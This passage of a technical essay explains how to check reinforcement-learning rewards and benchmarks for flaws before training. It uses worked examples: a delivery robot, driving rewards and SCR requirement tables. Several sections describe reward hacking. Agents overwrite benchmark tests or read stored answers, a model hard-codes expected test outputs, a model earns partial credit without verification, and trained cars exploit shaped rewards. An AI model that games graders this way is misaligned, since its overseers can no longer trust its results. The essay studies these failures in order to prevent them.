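Here *D* stands for the assumptions about the environment, *S* for the specification and *R* for the requirements. The symbol ⊨ means that *R* holds whenever *D* and *S* hold. Applied to a reward, the formula becomes the disputable claim that, if the world satisfies *D*, behaviour that earns a high return gives the designers what they want. For the delivery robot, *D* includes the assumption that the parcel stays on the platform. If the parcel falls off halfway, the robot still earns 10 points for reaching the destination, because the reward depends on the robot's position and not the weight it carries.

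### The questions applied to a published specification

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) come closest to doing this kind of check before training. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, they adapted AMLAS, a method for arguing that a machine learning component is safe, and demonstrated their version on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per step. It has to reach its goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones.

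The team did a hazard study before training and concluded that about 20 steps in unsafe zones could seriously endanger the goods, so they limited each mission to 20 such steps. They also required the vehicle to arrive with energy left at least 60% of the time and to collide on no more than 10% of missions.

The reward at each step is *R*ₜ = *r*ₜ − *c*ₜ. The first term, *r*ₜ = β(*D*ₜ₋₁ − *D*ₜ), rewards progress, where *D*ₜ here means the distance to the goal and β is a constant. The second term, *c*ₜ, is a penalty, which the paper gives as −0.1 in an unsafe zone and −10 on contact with the obstacle.

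Several of the questions reveal problems in the printed cost. It has no value for an ordinary step outside the unsafe zones, though the team presumably meant zero, and it doesn't specify which value applies if the vehicle hits the obstacle inside an unsafe zone. The signs are a bigger problem. Subtracting −10 adds 10, so the printed formula rewards the vehicle for colliding. The team's program almost certainly had the sign right, since the trained vehicle hit the obstacle in only 7.56% of tests, but another team working from the printed formula would reproduce the mistake. Calculating the reward for one collision by hand is enough to catch the error.

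The progress term does well on the question about undoing and repeating. Over a whole episode the intermediate distances cancel, leaving β(*D*₀ − *D*ₙ), which depends only on the first and last distances, so driving back and forth earns nothing. For the same reason, a vehicle that stops just short of the goal earns almost as much as one that arrives, and without discounting, a slow arrival earns as much as a fast one.

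That second property matters because the reward has no energy term, even though the vehicle must arrive before its energy runs out. The controller doesn't receive the energy level either, since all 48 of its inputs are range readings. Training episodes last up to 500 steps, twice as long as the energy supply. Imrie and colleagues chose this limit to encourage exploration, and they recorded that reason. As a result, the vehicle could earn progress reward in training on steps after its energy would have run out in service.

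The team then ran 1,000 test trials, each of which ended when the vehicle reached the goal, hit the obstacle or ran out of energy. It reached the goal in 60.2% of the trials. Subtracting those and the collisions leaves about 32% of the trials, in which it must have run out of energy. Nobody trained the vehicle with an energy term, so it is unclear how much one would have helped, but a reviewer could have asked about energy before training began.

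The team also tested a different limit on unsafe zones from the one in the requirement. The requirement allows at most 20 steps in these zones per mission, but the team compared that limit with the average over all missions, which was 15.94. Many missions could exceed 20 steps without pushing the average above 20. The reward doesn't include the limit at all, because it subtracts the same 0.1 for the fifth step in a zone as for the twenty-fifth.

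### Coding tasks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* provides more criteria for coding tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied 17 benchmarks, or collections of test tasks, for AI agents and compiled a checklist for people who build them. A benchmark measures a model instead of training it, but it has the same parts as a training task: instructions, an environment and a grader.

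Their examples illustrate some of the questions in the right-hand column. In KernelBench, where models write code for graphics processors, the correct answers stayed in the processor's memory, and a submitted program could read them there. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list and overwrite the contents without the password, so it could earn a perfect score by replacing every test with one that always passes. In OSWorld, 13 of 46 browser problems broke because the websites they relied on had changed.

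Zhu and colleagues also recommend writing an automatic solver to show that each task can be completed as configured, detecting service outages and stopping the evaluation when they occur, and comparing both the files that should have changed and those that should not. All of this can happen before training.

Partial credit needs particular care. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write formal specifications for programs. The reward adds points for output that the system can extract, compile and verify, and for completeness as measured by tests. A specification must pass verification before it can earn completeness points. When the team removed that condition, completeness rose far above that of the other versions, but the share of specifications that passed verification fell below its level before reinforcement learning. The model had learned to earn completeness points without passing verification.

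The question about safe endings applies to impossible tasks. Zhu and colleagues found an example in τ-bench, which tests customer service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader checks that the booking records are unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks.

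Coding tasks often have the opposite gap, with no reward for refusing. Suppose the tests contradict the problem statement, and the reward is 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise. A model that reports the contradiction gets 0, while one that writes a program to recognise the tests and print the expected outputs gets 1. A reward of 0.3 for reporting would still be less than the reward for cheating. It would also create a new problem on difficult but solvable tasks, since a model that expects to pass less than 30% of the time would get more reward by reporting a contradiction. As long as the grader can't distinguish cheating from success, any reward for reporting that exceeds the reward for cheating would also exceed the reward for solving the task, so the designer has to repair the grader first.

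### The delivery robot in a blocked aisle

Part of a first form for the warehouse robot might look like this:

| Question | What the specification provides | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Can the robot undo a delivery and repeat it? | Delivery ends the episode | Not applicable, because no step follows a delivery |
| What does the reward pay if the contact sensor fails? | The step cost only, and the episode continues after a collision | Open |
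| Which recorded signals does the reward ignore? | Battery level, weight on the platform, distance from people | Open |
| What does the reward pay at the time limit? | Nothing beyond the step costs | Open |
| Does every state have a path to a safe ending that pays more than the unsafe ones? | Not in a blocked aisle | Open |

The last row takes a short calculation. If an obstacle blocks the only aisle, the robot cannot deliver, so the episode can end in two ways. Waiting for the time limit returns 200 × (−0.1) = −20. Driving into the obstacle on the first step returns −5 − 0.1 = −5.1. Colliding gives the higher return, so training would reinforce collisions.

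The same problem occurs in clear aisles when the route is long. A delivery on step *n* returns 10 − 0.1*n*, so if it takes more than 151 steps, the robot would do better to hit something immediately and get −5.1. Each number in this reward looks reasonable on its own, so a reviewer has to compare whole episodes to see the fault.

The designer could try to fix this by adding a "report and stop" action that ends the episode and calls for help. If its penalty is 3 and the collision penalty stays at 5, reporting at once returns −3.1 and colliding at once returns −5.1, so the robot no longer has a reason to collide in a blocked aisle. But a delivery that takes *n* steps returns 10 − 0.1*n*, which is less than −3.1 whenever *n* is greater than 131. The robot would therefore abandon every delivery longer than 131 steps, even with nothing in its way.

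The designer needs to rank the outcomes before choosing the numbers. Suppose any delivery within the time limit is better than a report, a report is better than waiting uselessly, and anything is better than a collision. Penalties of 12 for a report and 50 for a collision produce this order for a robot at the start of an episode. The last column of the next table adds a penalty of 15 for reaching the time limit.

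| Outcome | Original reward | Report −3, collision −5 | Report −12, collision −50 | The same, with −15 at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest delivery (step 200) | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Report on the first step | not available | −3.1 | −12.1 | −12.1 |
| Wait for the time limit | −20 | −20 | −20 | −35 |
| Collide on the first step | −5.1 | −5.1 | −50.1 | −50.1 |

The time-limit penalty is necessary because a robot may discover the obstacle late. Suppose it has already driven for 80 steps and has 120 left. The penalty for the first 80 is the same whatever it does next, so only the rest of the episode affects which action is better. Waiting until the end reduces the reward by 12, while reporting reduces it by 12.1. Without the time-limit penalty, a robot with 120 steps or fewer left therefore earns more by standing still until time runs out, and nobody learns that the aisle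 is blocked. A reviewer would miss this problem by comparing outcomes only from the start of the episode, but would find it by asking about the time limit again after the repair.

Three inequalities give the whole range of penalties that work. Let *x* be the penalty for reporting, *y* the penalty at the time limit and *z* the penalty for a collision.

- The slowest delivery has to beat an immediate report: 10 − 20 > −*x* − 0.1, so *x* > 9.9.
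- A report has to beat waiting even when one step is left: −*x* − 0.1 > −*y* − 0.1, so *y* > *x*.
- Waiting has to beat a collision even when all 200 steps are left: −20 − *y* > −*z* − 0.1, so *z* > *y* + 19.9.

The values 12, 15 and 50 satisfy all three. In the first attempted repair, *x* was 3, far below the minimum of 9.9.

If the robot delivers on step 200, it meets the conditions for both the delivery and time-limit endings. If the program still applies the new time-limit penalty, that delivery returns −25 instead of −10, which is worse than reporting. The specification has to state that a delivery or report on the last step takes precedence over the time limit.

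The calculation assumes no discount, and a discount can reverse the result. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for waiting 200 steps falls from 20 to about 8.7, and the time-limit penalty of 15 counts for only about 2. Waiting from the start then returns about −10.7, which beats reporting at −12.1. To make reporting better again, the designer would have to raise the time-limit penalty above roughly 25.4. The discount factor is usually a setting of the learning algorithm, in a different file from the reward, so whoever does the arithmetic has to look it up.

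The form should also record whether the robot can observe how many steps remain. If it can't, it can't tell whether a delivery that needs 50 more steps can finish in time, much as Imrie and colleagues' vehicle could not observe its energy. The form should also list the assumption that somebody receives the report and clears the aisle. The comparisons treat every outcome as certain, so they don't cover how much risk of a collision the robot would accept to save time.

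### Who should answer, and when

The designer of a reward knows why each number is there, but is likely to overlook the same cases a second time and may not know how the outcomes should be ranked. For example, whether a delivery after 190 steps is better than an early call for help depends on how the warehouse works. The designer can show the warehouse manager pairs of rows from the table of outcomes and ask which they would prefer, which the manager can answer without reading any code.

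Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, built a method around such comparisons. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a few measurable features. For pandemic lockdown rules, these might be the share of people in critical condition, the severity of the restrictions and the hospital capacity. The method then generates pairs of imagined outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. It calculates each feature's weight from the stated preferences. The outcomes in a pair differ in at most two features, which the team expected would make them easier to compare.

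The method needs no training run and no data from the environment. In simulations of lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving, its rewards matched the true reward's ranking of episodes more closely than rewards that a language model wrote directly. Giving the language model an extremely detailed description of the true reward, rather than none, often didn't improve the rewards it wrote directly. This is a good reason to ask for preferences between concrete outcomes instead of a general description of the goal. But a formula or a language model supplied the preferences in these experiments, so the results don't show how consistently a warehouse manager would answer.

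A second reviewer should look for an episode where the form fails. Imrie and colleagues separate these roles in testing by having an independent team write a verification plan that the developers can't see. That team started some trials close to the obstacle, whereas the developers had used random starting positions. The vehicle had passed the developers' tests, but from the closer positions it reached the goal only 57.6% of the time and spent an average of 23.48 steps in unsafe zones, failing two of its three requirements. The team ran these tests after training, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on reviews of written rewards. Still, a reviewer can choose difficult starting states on paper as easily as in a simulator.

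The first round of questions should come before the first training run, while changes are still easy to make. After that, any change to the reward, the grader, the tools, the starting states or the time limit means rechecking the rows it affects. Adding the robot's time-limit penalty, for example, required a new rule for step 200. Senczyszyn and colleagues make such changes routinely. They start with a trained agent, look for hazards, and then adjust the reward or the training conditions, for instance by adding a penalty for a drone that touches down too fast. They retrain and repeat the analysis until the remaining hazards are acceptable. Each added penalty is a new number that needs its own entries on the form.

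Gilbert and colleagues ask developers to schedule reviews of their own reports, to name events that would trigger an earlier revision, and to log what changed and why. For a training task, one such event should be the arrival of a more capable model, because an entry such as "not applicable, because the model cannot find the test files" depends on what the current model can do. The jet engine software that Atherton studied failed in a similar way, when a later change invalidated the reason for leaving out a rule.

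### What a filled-in form can hide

Anyone can write "chosen" next to a default value without thinking about it. If the robot's designer had entered "time limit: no penalty, chosen", the form would have looked complete, but the robot would still have waited in silence after a late discovery. Engineers found the original criteria hard to use as a checklist, and they are no easier to use for rewards.

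Open-ended questions help a little. Gilbert and colleagues designed their form to avoid simple answers such as yes or no. For instance, they ask which measures matter for oversight but are missing from the reward, and why the designers left them out. Designers have to write a list to answer "Which recorded signals does the reward ignore?", whereas they could just tick a box if asked "Does the reward cover all relevant signals?"

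A recorded reason can also be sound but leave a problem in the reward unaddressed. Imrie and colleagues gave exploration as the reason training episodes outlast the vehicle's energy supply. That reason is legitimate, but it doesn't address what reward the vehicle receives after step 250. Entries for numerical values should therefore include at least one worked episode, its return, and the less desirable episode with the closest return. A designer who has to write "waits 120 steps, −12; reports, −12.1" will see that waiting scores higher than reporting.

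*Automating ML for Science* (2026) includes a good example of a completed checklist. Its team built a set of research tasks for AI agents and answered Zhu and colleagues' checklist in an appendix. Most answers name a specific safeguard, such as having a separate agent compute each score so that the agent under test never runs its own grader. The team also states the main gap, that they had no results from human researchers for comparison. But they were assessing their own work, and a reader can't tell from their answers how hard they looked for other gaps.

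An outsider can check a completed form by testing a few of its answers. Zhu and colleagues ran experiments to follow up the problems their checklist found in existing benchmarks. In one of them, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. A reviewer can run similar tests on a new task without training an agent, such as running the test suite on an empty code change or calculating the return for a robot that never moves, and then compare the results with the answers on the form.

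## Checking what the reward counts and how it trades outcomes

The repaired delivery robot's specification covers every question about inputs, timing and endings, and its penalties rank outcomes correctly when each is certain. But the form doesn't record how much collision risk the robot should accept to complete a delivery. Although nobody chose a figure, the penalties of 12 and 50 imply one of about 20% for a delivery of average length.

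In 2021, Knox and colleagues published eight checks for errors in what a reward counts and how it weighs one outcome against another, and tried them on rewards for self-driving cars. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a flaw, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What the reviewer looks for | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of doing the task instead of its outcome | Before training |
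| 2. Preference mismatch | Two episodes that people rank one way and the returns rank the other | Before training |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A gamble with a high expected return that people would refuse | Before training |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Unwanted behaviour that raises the return | With a trained policy |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that people care about and the reward leaves out | Before training |
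| 6. Redundant attributes | One outcome that two parts of the reward both count | Before training |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward whose only reason is that a trained system did badly | Once test runs have begun |
| 8. Incomplete description | No stated ending conditions, discount factor or time step, or a partly described reward | Before training |

### Comparing whole episodes

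The second check compares returns, as with the delivery robot, but for two episodes where everyone agrees which is better. If the returns put even one such pair in the wrong order, the reward is flawed, though one pair doesn't show how serious the flaw is. In his 2024 lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls this the most powerful method he knows for finding a misaligned reward.

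To see how published rewards would do, Knox and colleagues collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They took every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues and added some from respected driving venues. They chose ten arbitrarily for close study. In nine of the ten a collision was possible, so the team could compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash, but seven of the nine rewards give the crash the higher return. (One of the seven comes from a racing video game, where crashes matter less.)

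The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, is one of the seven. It gives 1 point per metre of progress, so a car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route gets 500 points for distance, plus 3 for its gain in speed. It loses 2 points for leaving its lane in the crash and, on Knox and colleagues' reading of the damage scale, another 0.00002 for total damage. The crash therefore scores about 501 points, compared with 0 for staying parked. Knox and colleagues had to assume the length of the route and the speed of the car, and they ignored discounting, but no reasonable change to those assumptions would close the gap.

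A more recent reward fails the same comparison. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) rewards a simulated car only for progress. The car gets 100 points for completing the route, but its progress earns less while it is breaking a minor rule such as the speed limit. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 point, so a car that crashes halfway gets 49 points, while a parked car gets none. The designers kept the penalty small so that early in training, when the car still crashes often, it would get more reward for driving than for staying parked. Their planner scored 64 on a CARLA benchmark, where two earlier planners trained by reinforcement learning scored 22 and 7.

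A car that finishes the route without an infraction still earns the highest return under this reward. If training gets close to that behaviour, ranking the worse outcomes in the wrong order does little harm. The order matters when the car can't drive a route safely, such as in thick fog, and must either risk a likely crash or stay parked. The benchmark wouldn't reveal the wrong order, because it multiplies progress by a penalty factor and so also scores a car that crashes halfway along the route above one that stays parked.

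### How much risk is acceptable

Two of the nine driving rewards put the parked car above the crash. The third check tests such rewards with a gamble. The reviewer chooses a safe alternative, a success and a crash, and finds the probability of success *p* at which the gamble and the safe alternative have the same expected return:

*p* × *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash) = *G*(safe alternative)

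This *p* is the indifference point. If the true chance of success is above *p*, meaning the crash risk is below 1 − *p*, attempting the task earns more reward on average than the safe alternative. The reviewer compares 1 − *p* with the highest crash risk that people would accept.

One of the two rewards, from a 2018 paper on crossing junctions, gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues estimated a return of 0.8 for a successful crossing in four seconds, −10.1 for a crash halfway, and −1 for waiting until the 20-second limit. Solving the equation gives a success probability of *p* = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835, so driving out has a higher expected return than waiting as long as the risk of a crash is below 16.5%, equivalent to one collision every 0.11 km. Under the other reward, for driving through crowds, the threshold is about 3.8%,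 or one collision every 1.02 km.

For comparison, the team estimated how far American drivers travel between police-recorded collisions. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's, and even the strictest allows about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre. The comparison is a little harsh, because these two tasks consist entirely of a junction or a crowded scene, whereas a teenager also drives on empty roads. The estimate for drunk teenagers is also rough, but neither problem comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

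The delivery robot's safe alternative is to report and stop. A delivery that takes 100 steps returns 10 − 10 = 0, a collision on step 100 returns −50 − 10 = −60, and reporting on the first step returns −12.1.

*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × (−60) = −12.1, so 1 − *p* = 12.1 / 60 ≈ 0.20

The robot earns more by attempting the delivery than by calling for help unless its chance of a collision is above about 20%. This threshold also changes with the length of the trip. On any given step, delivering returns 60 points more than colliding, so the threshold is the advantage of delivering over calling for help, divided by 60. For a 20-step delivery that is 20.1 / 60, or about 34%, and for a 200-step delivery it is 2.1 / 60, or 3.5%. A warehouse manager probably wouldn't want the robot to accept nearly ten times the risk on short trips.

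The indifference point doesn't predict how often the trained robot will crash. If the robot can avoid collisions without taking extra steps, it earns more reward by avoiding them, whatever the size of the penalty. The size matters when the safer route is longer. A shortcut that saves 10 steps is worth 1 point, so training favours it if it adds less than 1/60, or about 1.7 percentage points, to the risk of a collision.

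Suppose the manager would accept one collision in 1,000 attempts at a 100-step delivery. The collision would then need a return of −12,100, which requires a penalty of 12,090 instead of 50. The three inequalities in the previous section allow this because they set only a minimum for the collision penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest choosing such weights by putting a price on every outcome. They were surprised by how often a price already exists. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. The manager can price a damaged shelf or a late parcel more easily than a life.

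Very large penalties can also cause problems. Some learning algorithms clip each reward to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, the robot's penalties for reporting and for colliding both become −1. Knox therefore recommends checking how the algorithm changes rewards before it learns from them. A large penalty can also teach a system that still drives badly to stop moving altogether. Jaeger and colleagues avoided this by making their penalty small. Knox and colleagues instead suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the collision penalty to its true value during training. Either remedy would leave the final reward with the right risk tolerance, but Knox and colleagues did not test them.

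The same equation determines when a language model gains by guessing. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests assistants that answer questions from a knowledge base, and scores a correct answer as 1, a wrong one as −4 and a refusal as 0. Setting *p* − 4(1 − *p*) equal to 0 gives *p* = 0.8, so answering has a higher expected score than refusing only if the model is more than 80% likely to be right. With no penalty for mistakes, a guess can never score worse than a refusal. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a similar rule as a training reward, with a threshold τ that can vary by question. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and a refusal 0, so answering and refusing have the same expected reward when the model's chance of being right is τ. The paper notes that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its chance of being right. The delivery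 robot would likewise have to estimate its risk of a collision before it could act on any threshold.

Solving the equation also catches mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions should state the confidence threshold above which answering raises the expected score. It pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer. With that penalty, however, answering raises the expected score at any confidence above 67%. A 75% threshold needs a penalty of 3.

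### Rewards for the method instead of the outcome

Success is often so rare early in training that the system has almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add small rewards for behaviour that they expect to lead to success, which is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 driving publications did this, and thought two more arguable. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, to overtake, or to steer straight at all times. In some situations, such rewards encourage the wrong behaviour. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

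The first check is whether the designers used a shaping method known to be safe or made a persuasive case for their own. The team studied eight of the 13 publications closely, and none of them separated the hints from the true reward or argued that the hints were harmless. Two acknowledged the shaping, and one of those reported that, as a side effect, a racing car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the fastest line.

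A shaping reward meant as a hint can change the task. Suppose the designer adds 0.3 points for every step that brings the delivery robot closer to its destination, which is 20 steps away. Driving straight there returns 10 − 2 + 6 = 14. But the robot can also drive back and forth and deliver on step 200, taking 110 steps towards the destination and 90 away. That returns 10 − 20 + 33 = 23, so the robot learns to delay the delivery.

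The best-known safe method, potential-based shaping, prevents this by charging for every step back what it paid for the step forward. The designer gives each state a potential Φ, here −0.3 times the distance to the destination, and adds the change in potential to the reward:

*R′*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. With no discount, the direct delivery still returns 14, and the dawdling one now returns 10 − 20 + 33 − 27 = −4. The gap of 18 points is the same as without any hint. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that such shaping never changes the order of two behaviours with the same starting conditions. The intermediate potentials cancel, like the distances in the simulated vehicle's progress term, and over an endless episode only the starting potential is left.

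Their proof covers tasks that never end, so a designer whose tasks do end has to handle the endings carefully. A robot that collides one step from its destination would keep 5.7 points for its progress, while one that reports from its starting point would get none. If the designer sets the potential to 0 at every ending, each episode from that starting point gains the same 6 points, which preserves the original ranking of outcomes.

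To measure the benefits and drawbacks of shaping, Jaeger and colleagues trained cars with their own plain reward and with a popular shaped one, which rewards the right speed, position and heading. They also varied the number of samples used in each policy update. With 256 samples per update, the shaped reward led to a score of 34 and the plain reward to 21. With 1,024, the score fell to 2 with the shaped reward and rose to 38 with the plain one. The car trained with the shaped reward had become stuck in a habit of not driving on many routes, which kept its position and heading perfect. This is one shaped reward in one simulator, but it explains why designers keep using shaping that later limits performance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that shaping is still used and effective, but warns that combining it with safety rewards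 can leave a car following slow traffic indefinitely.

### What the reward leaves out or counts twice

For the fifth check, the reviewer lists the outcomes that matter and checks whether the reward counts each one. Knox and colleagues' list for driving includes progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. A reward that counts progress but not the passengers' experience will tend to produce hard braking and acceleration.

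An attribute can be on the list and still have the wrong measure. For example, the obvious measure of progress is the share of the route that the car has covered. Under that measure, a car that always stops halfway earns the same reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, because both cover half the route on average. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second car as a taxi, and so would most people.

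The sixth check is for redundant attributes, which are two terms that measure the same outcome. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice. Neither term can simply be deleted, because the collision term also covers injured people and the repair term also covers wear from rough driving. The designer has to split the collision penalty into its parts and remove only the part for repairs.

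The eighth check is for a complete description of the problem, which only one of the ten closely studied papers gave. That paper used a discount factor of 0.9 and time steps of a tenth of a second. Since 0.9²² is about 0.1, a collision 2.2 seconds ahead counts for about a tenth of its penalty, and one 4.4 seconds ahead for about a hundredth. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty would take about 23 seconds to shrink to a tenth. A reader who knows the penalty but not the discount factor and time step can't tell how much a future collision counts.

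### Checks that depend on test runs

A reviewer can find some loopholes before training, for instance by asking whether the system can undo a rewarded event and repeat it. Knox and colleagues' fourth check is for loopholes nobody thought of, so it starts from a trained policy that does something odd. The reviewer calculates the return of an episode with the odd behaviour, changes the episode as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculates the return again. If the original return is higher, the reward encourages the behaviour. Otherwise, the learning algorithm may not have found anything better yet.

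Some of the cars that Jaeger and colleagues trained with the shaped reward learned to wait at green traffic lights. The reward gave points for matching the ideal speed, which is zero at a red light. Red phases in the simulator are long and green ones short, so a car that waited through the green could soon collect easy points again at the next red. Most of the cars eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights.

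A language model can produce tens of thousands of episodes between checks, too many for anyone to watch. Zarov and colleagues look for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, since these usually come from a model that gives the same answer every time. They also take the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, rebuild the work that the grader scored, and examine what it does. High scores are a sensible place to look because gaming a reward raises the score. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models, recommends saving every attempt in full with each component of its reward, so that the team can use old runs to answer new questions.

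The seventh check is whether the designer adjusted the reward until a trained policy's behaviour looked right. This is a warning sign because a reward tuned to one algorithm may fail with another, or after longer training. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards this way. Knox and colleagues accept changing a reward after a test run in two cases: the designer is adjusting a separate shaping term, or has changed their mind about what the task is because of the run.

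Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested whether the warning is justified. They placed an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal was to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. Each reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The team trained agents with 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.04 to 0.12).

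They then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward for this grid. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did far better than their final one with at least one standard algorithm. Almost all the participants added hints, although the available algorithms could learn without them. Just over half submitted a reward whose best policy fails when food and water are far apart.

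Most participants had ranked the four conditions from best to worst and given each a number based on its rank. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 a step, or about 60 points over the 200 steps. An agent that fetches food has to walk back thirsty, and often hungry too, which scores −1 a step. The participant had compared single moments instead of whole episodes, so the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat.

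### Do the checks lead to better rewards?

The 2021 review shows that flaws were common in published rewards and that a reader could find them by calculation. It doesn't show how many flaws the checks miss, since Knox and colleagues had no independent list of the flaws in those rewards. They also didn't retrain a car with a corrected reward, so the review can't show that passing the checks improves driving. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. It also describes the checks as hard to do by hand, and the check for unintended incentives as impractical in a domain as complex as driving.

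Later experiments tested the preference comparison on its own. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues turned it into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car, but most people would stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and the rankings agree on the other five, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

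In their study, 11 practitioners repeatedly judged which of two finished rewards for the hunger-and-thirst grid was better. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw the scores. The "expert preferences" behind the scores came from the task's true measure of success, so they were more reliable than a real expert's would be.

Writing a reward is harder than choosing one. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone could watch 15 pairs of video clips, see which clip an expert preferred, and read each clip's return under the current weights. Six also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for their weights. Agents trained with the finished rewards from these six landed on the pad in 63% of attempts,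 compared with 20% for agents trained with the other participants' rewards.

This experiment is the closest anyone has come to showing that a check on the reward improves trained behaviour. The groups were tiny and results varied widely within them, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The comparison group already had what it needed to do the second check by hand, pair by pair, but apparently got little from it. Participants with the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it. The experiment also gave everyone the right eight attributes, so it tested only how people weigh outcomes, not whether the score helps when an attribute is missing.

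A reviewer using the score must choose which episodes to compare. In the grid, 12 well-chosen episodes gave nearly the same scores as 1,200. The episodes must differ in kind, because a score based on similar ones can miss a fault that appears only in other kinds. Both studies got this variety from agents trained with different rewards, but no such agents exist before the first training run. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid this problem by using imagined outcomes. From many imagined pairs, their program next presents the one whose ranking varies most across the weights that still fit the earlier answers. Some of the imagined outcomes could never happen, but a preference between them still narrows down the weights.

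## Finding gaps and contradictions by machine

Nearly every question on a completeness form takes judgement to answer. Two need much less once somebody has written the specification in a formal notation, because a program can then calculate whether the conditions in a given state cover every case and whether two of them can hold at once. A careful reader can do the same for the altitude switch, with its three altimeters, but the requirements for a combat aircraft take thousands of comparisons, and careful readers miss errors in them.

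### Gaps and overlaps in a table

Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw (1996), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, describe a program that checks requirements written as tables. The notation, called SCR, is the one that Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer later used for the altitude switch. One of the examples is a simplified safety system for a nuclear reactor, which adds coolant when water pressure falls too low unless the operator has overridden it:

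| Water pressure | Injection is off if | Injection is on if |
|---|---|---|
| High or permitted | always | never |
| Too low | the operator has overridden it | the operator has not overridden it |

For each row, the program joins the conditions with "or" and tests whether the result is always true (the covering condition). Then it joins each pair of conditions with "and" and tests whether the result is always false. If a typist drops the "not" from the last cell, both cells read "the operator has overridden it", and the program reports two faults. Injection must be both on and off when the operator has overridden the system, and the table gives no value when the operator hasn't.

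Each report includes the row and a combination of values that produces the fault, so the engineer doesn't have to search for the cause. Working row by row also keeps the calculation small. Other methods explore every state a system can reach, and the computation they need can grow exponentially with the size of the specification.

### A specification that two teams had already reviewed

Heitmeyer and colleagues tried the program on the requirements document for the flight software of the A-7, a US Navy attack aircraft. The software ran to more than 16,000 lines of assembly code. Two teams had carefully reviewed the document before it was published: computer scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory, including one of the paper's authors, and the engineers who maintained the software.

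The program checked 36 tables of conditions, with 98 rows in total, and reported 19 errors. Seventeen were real, all of them missing cases, and they were spread over 11 tables. The other two rows were correct, but the program didn't have the information about a pair of input devices needed to confirm that.

Sixteen of the 17 errors came from three variables. Nine times a table gave no behaviour for the third value of a variable called Slewing, and four times a table skipped some of the modes of a ground test. The remaining three arose when a revised document divided steering into four phases instead of three and nobody updated some of the tables. A designer who adds a new ending to a training task can easily make the same mistake.

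The only errors that reviewers left in these tables were missing cases. To explain this, Heitmeyer and colleagues point out that the table itself contains everything needed to spot an overlap. To spot a missing case, a reader has to know every value that a variable can take, and the document gave that information elsewhere or not at all.

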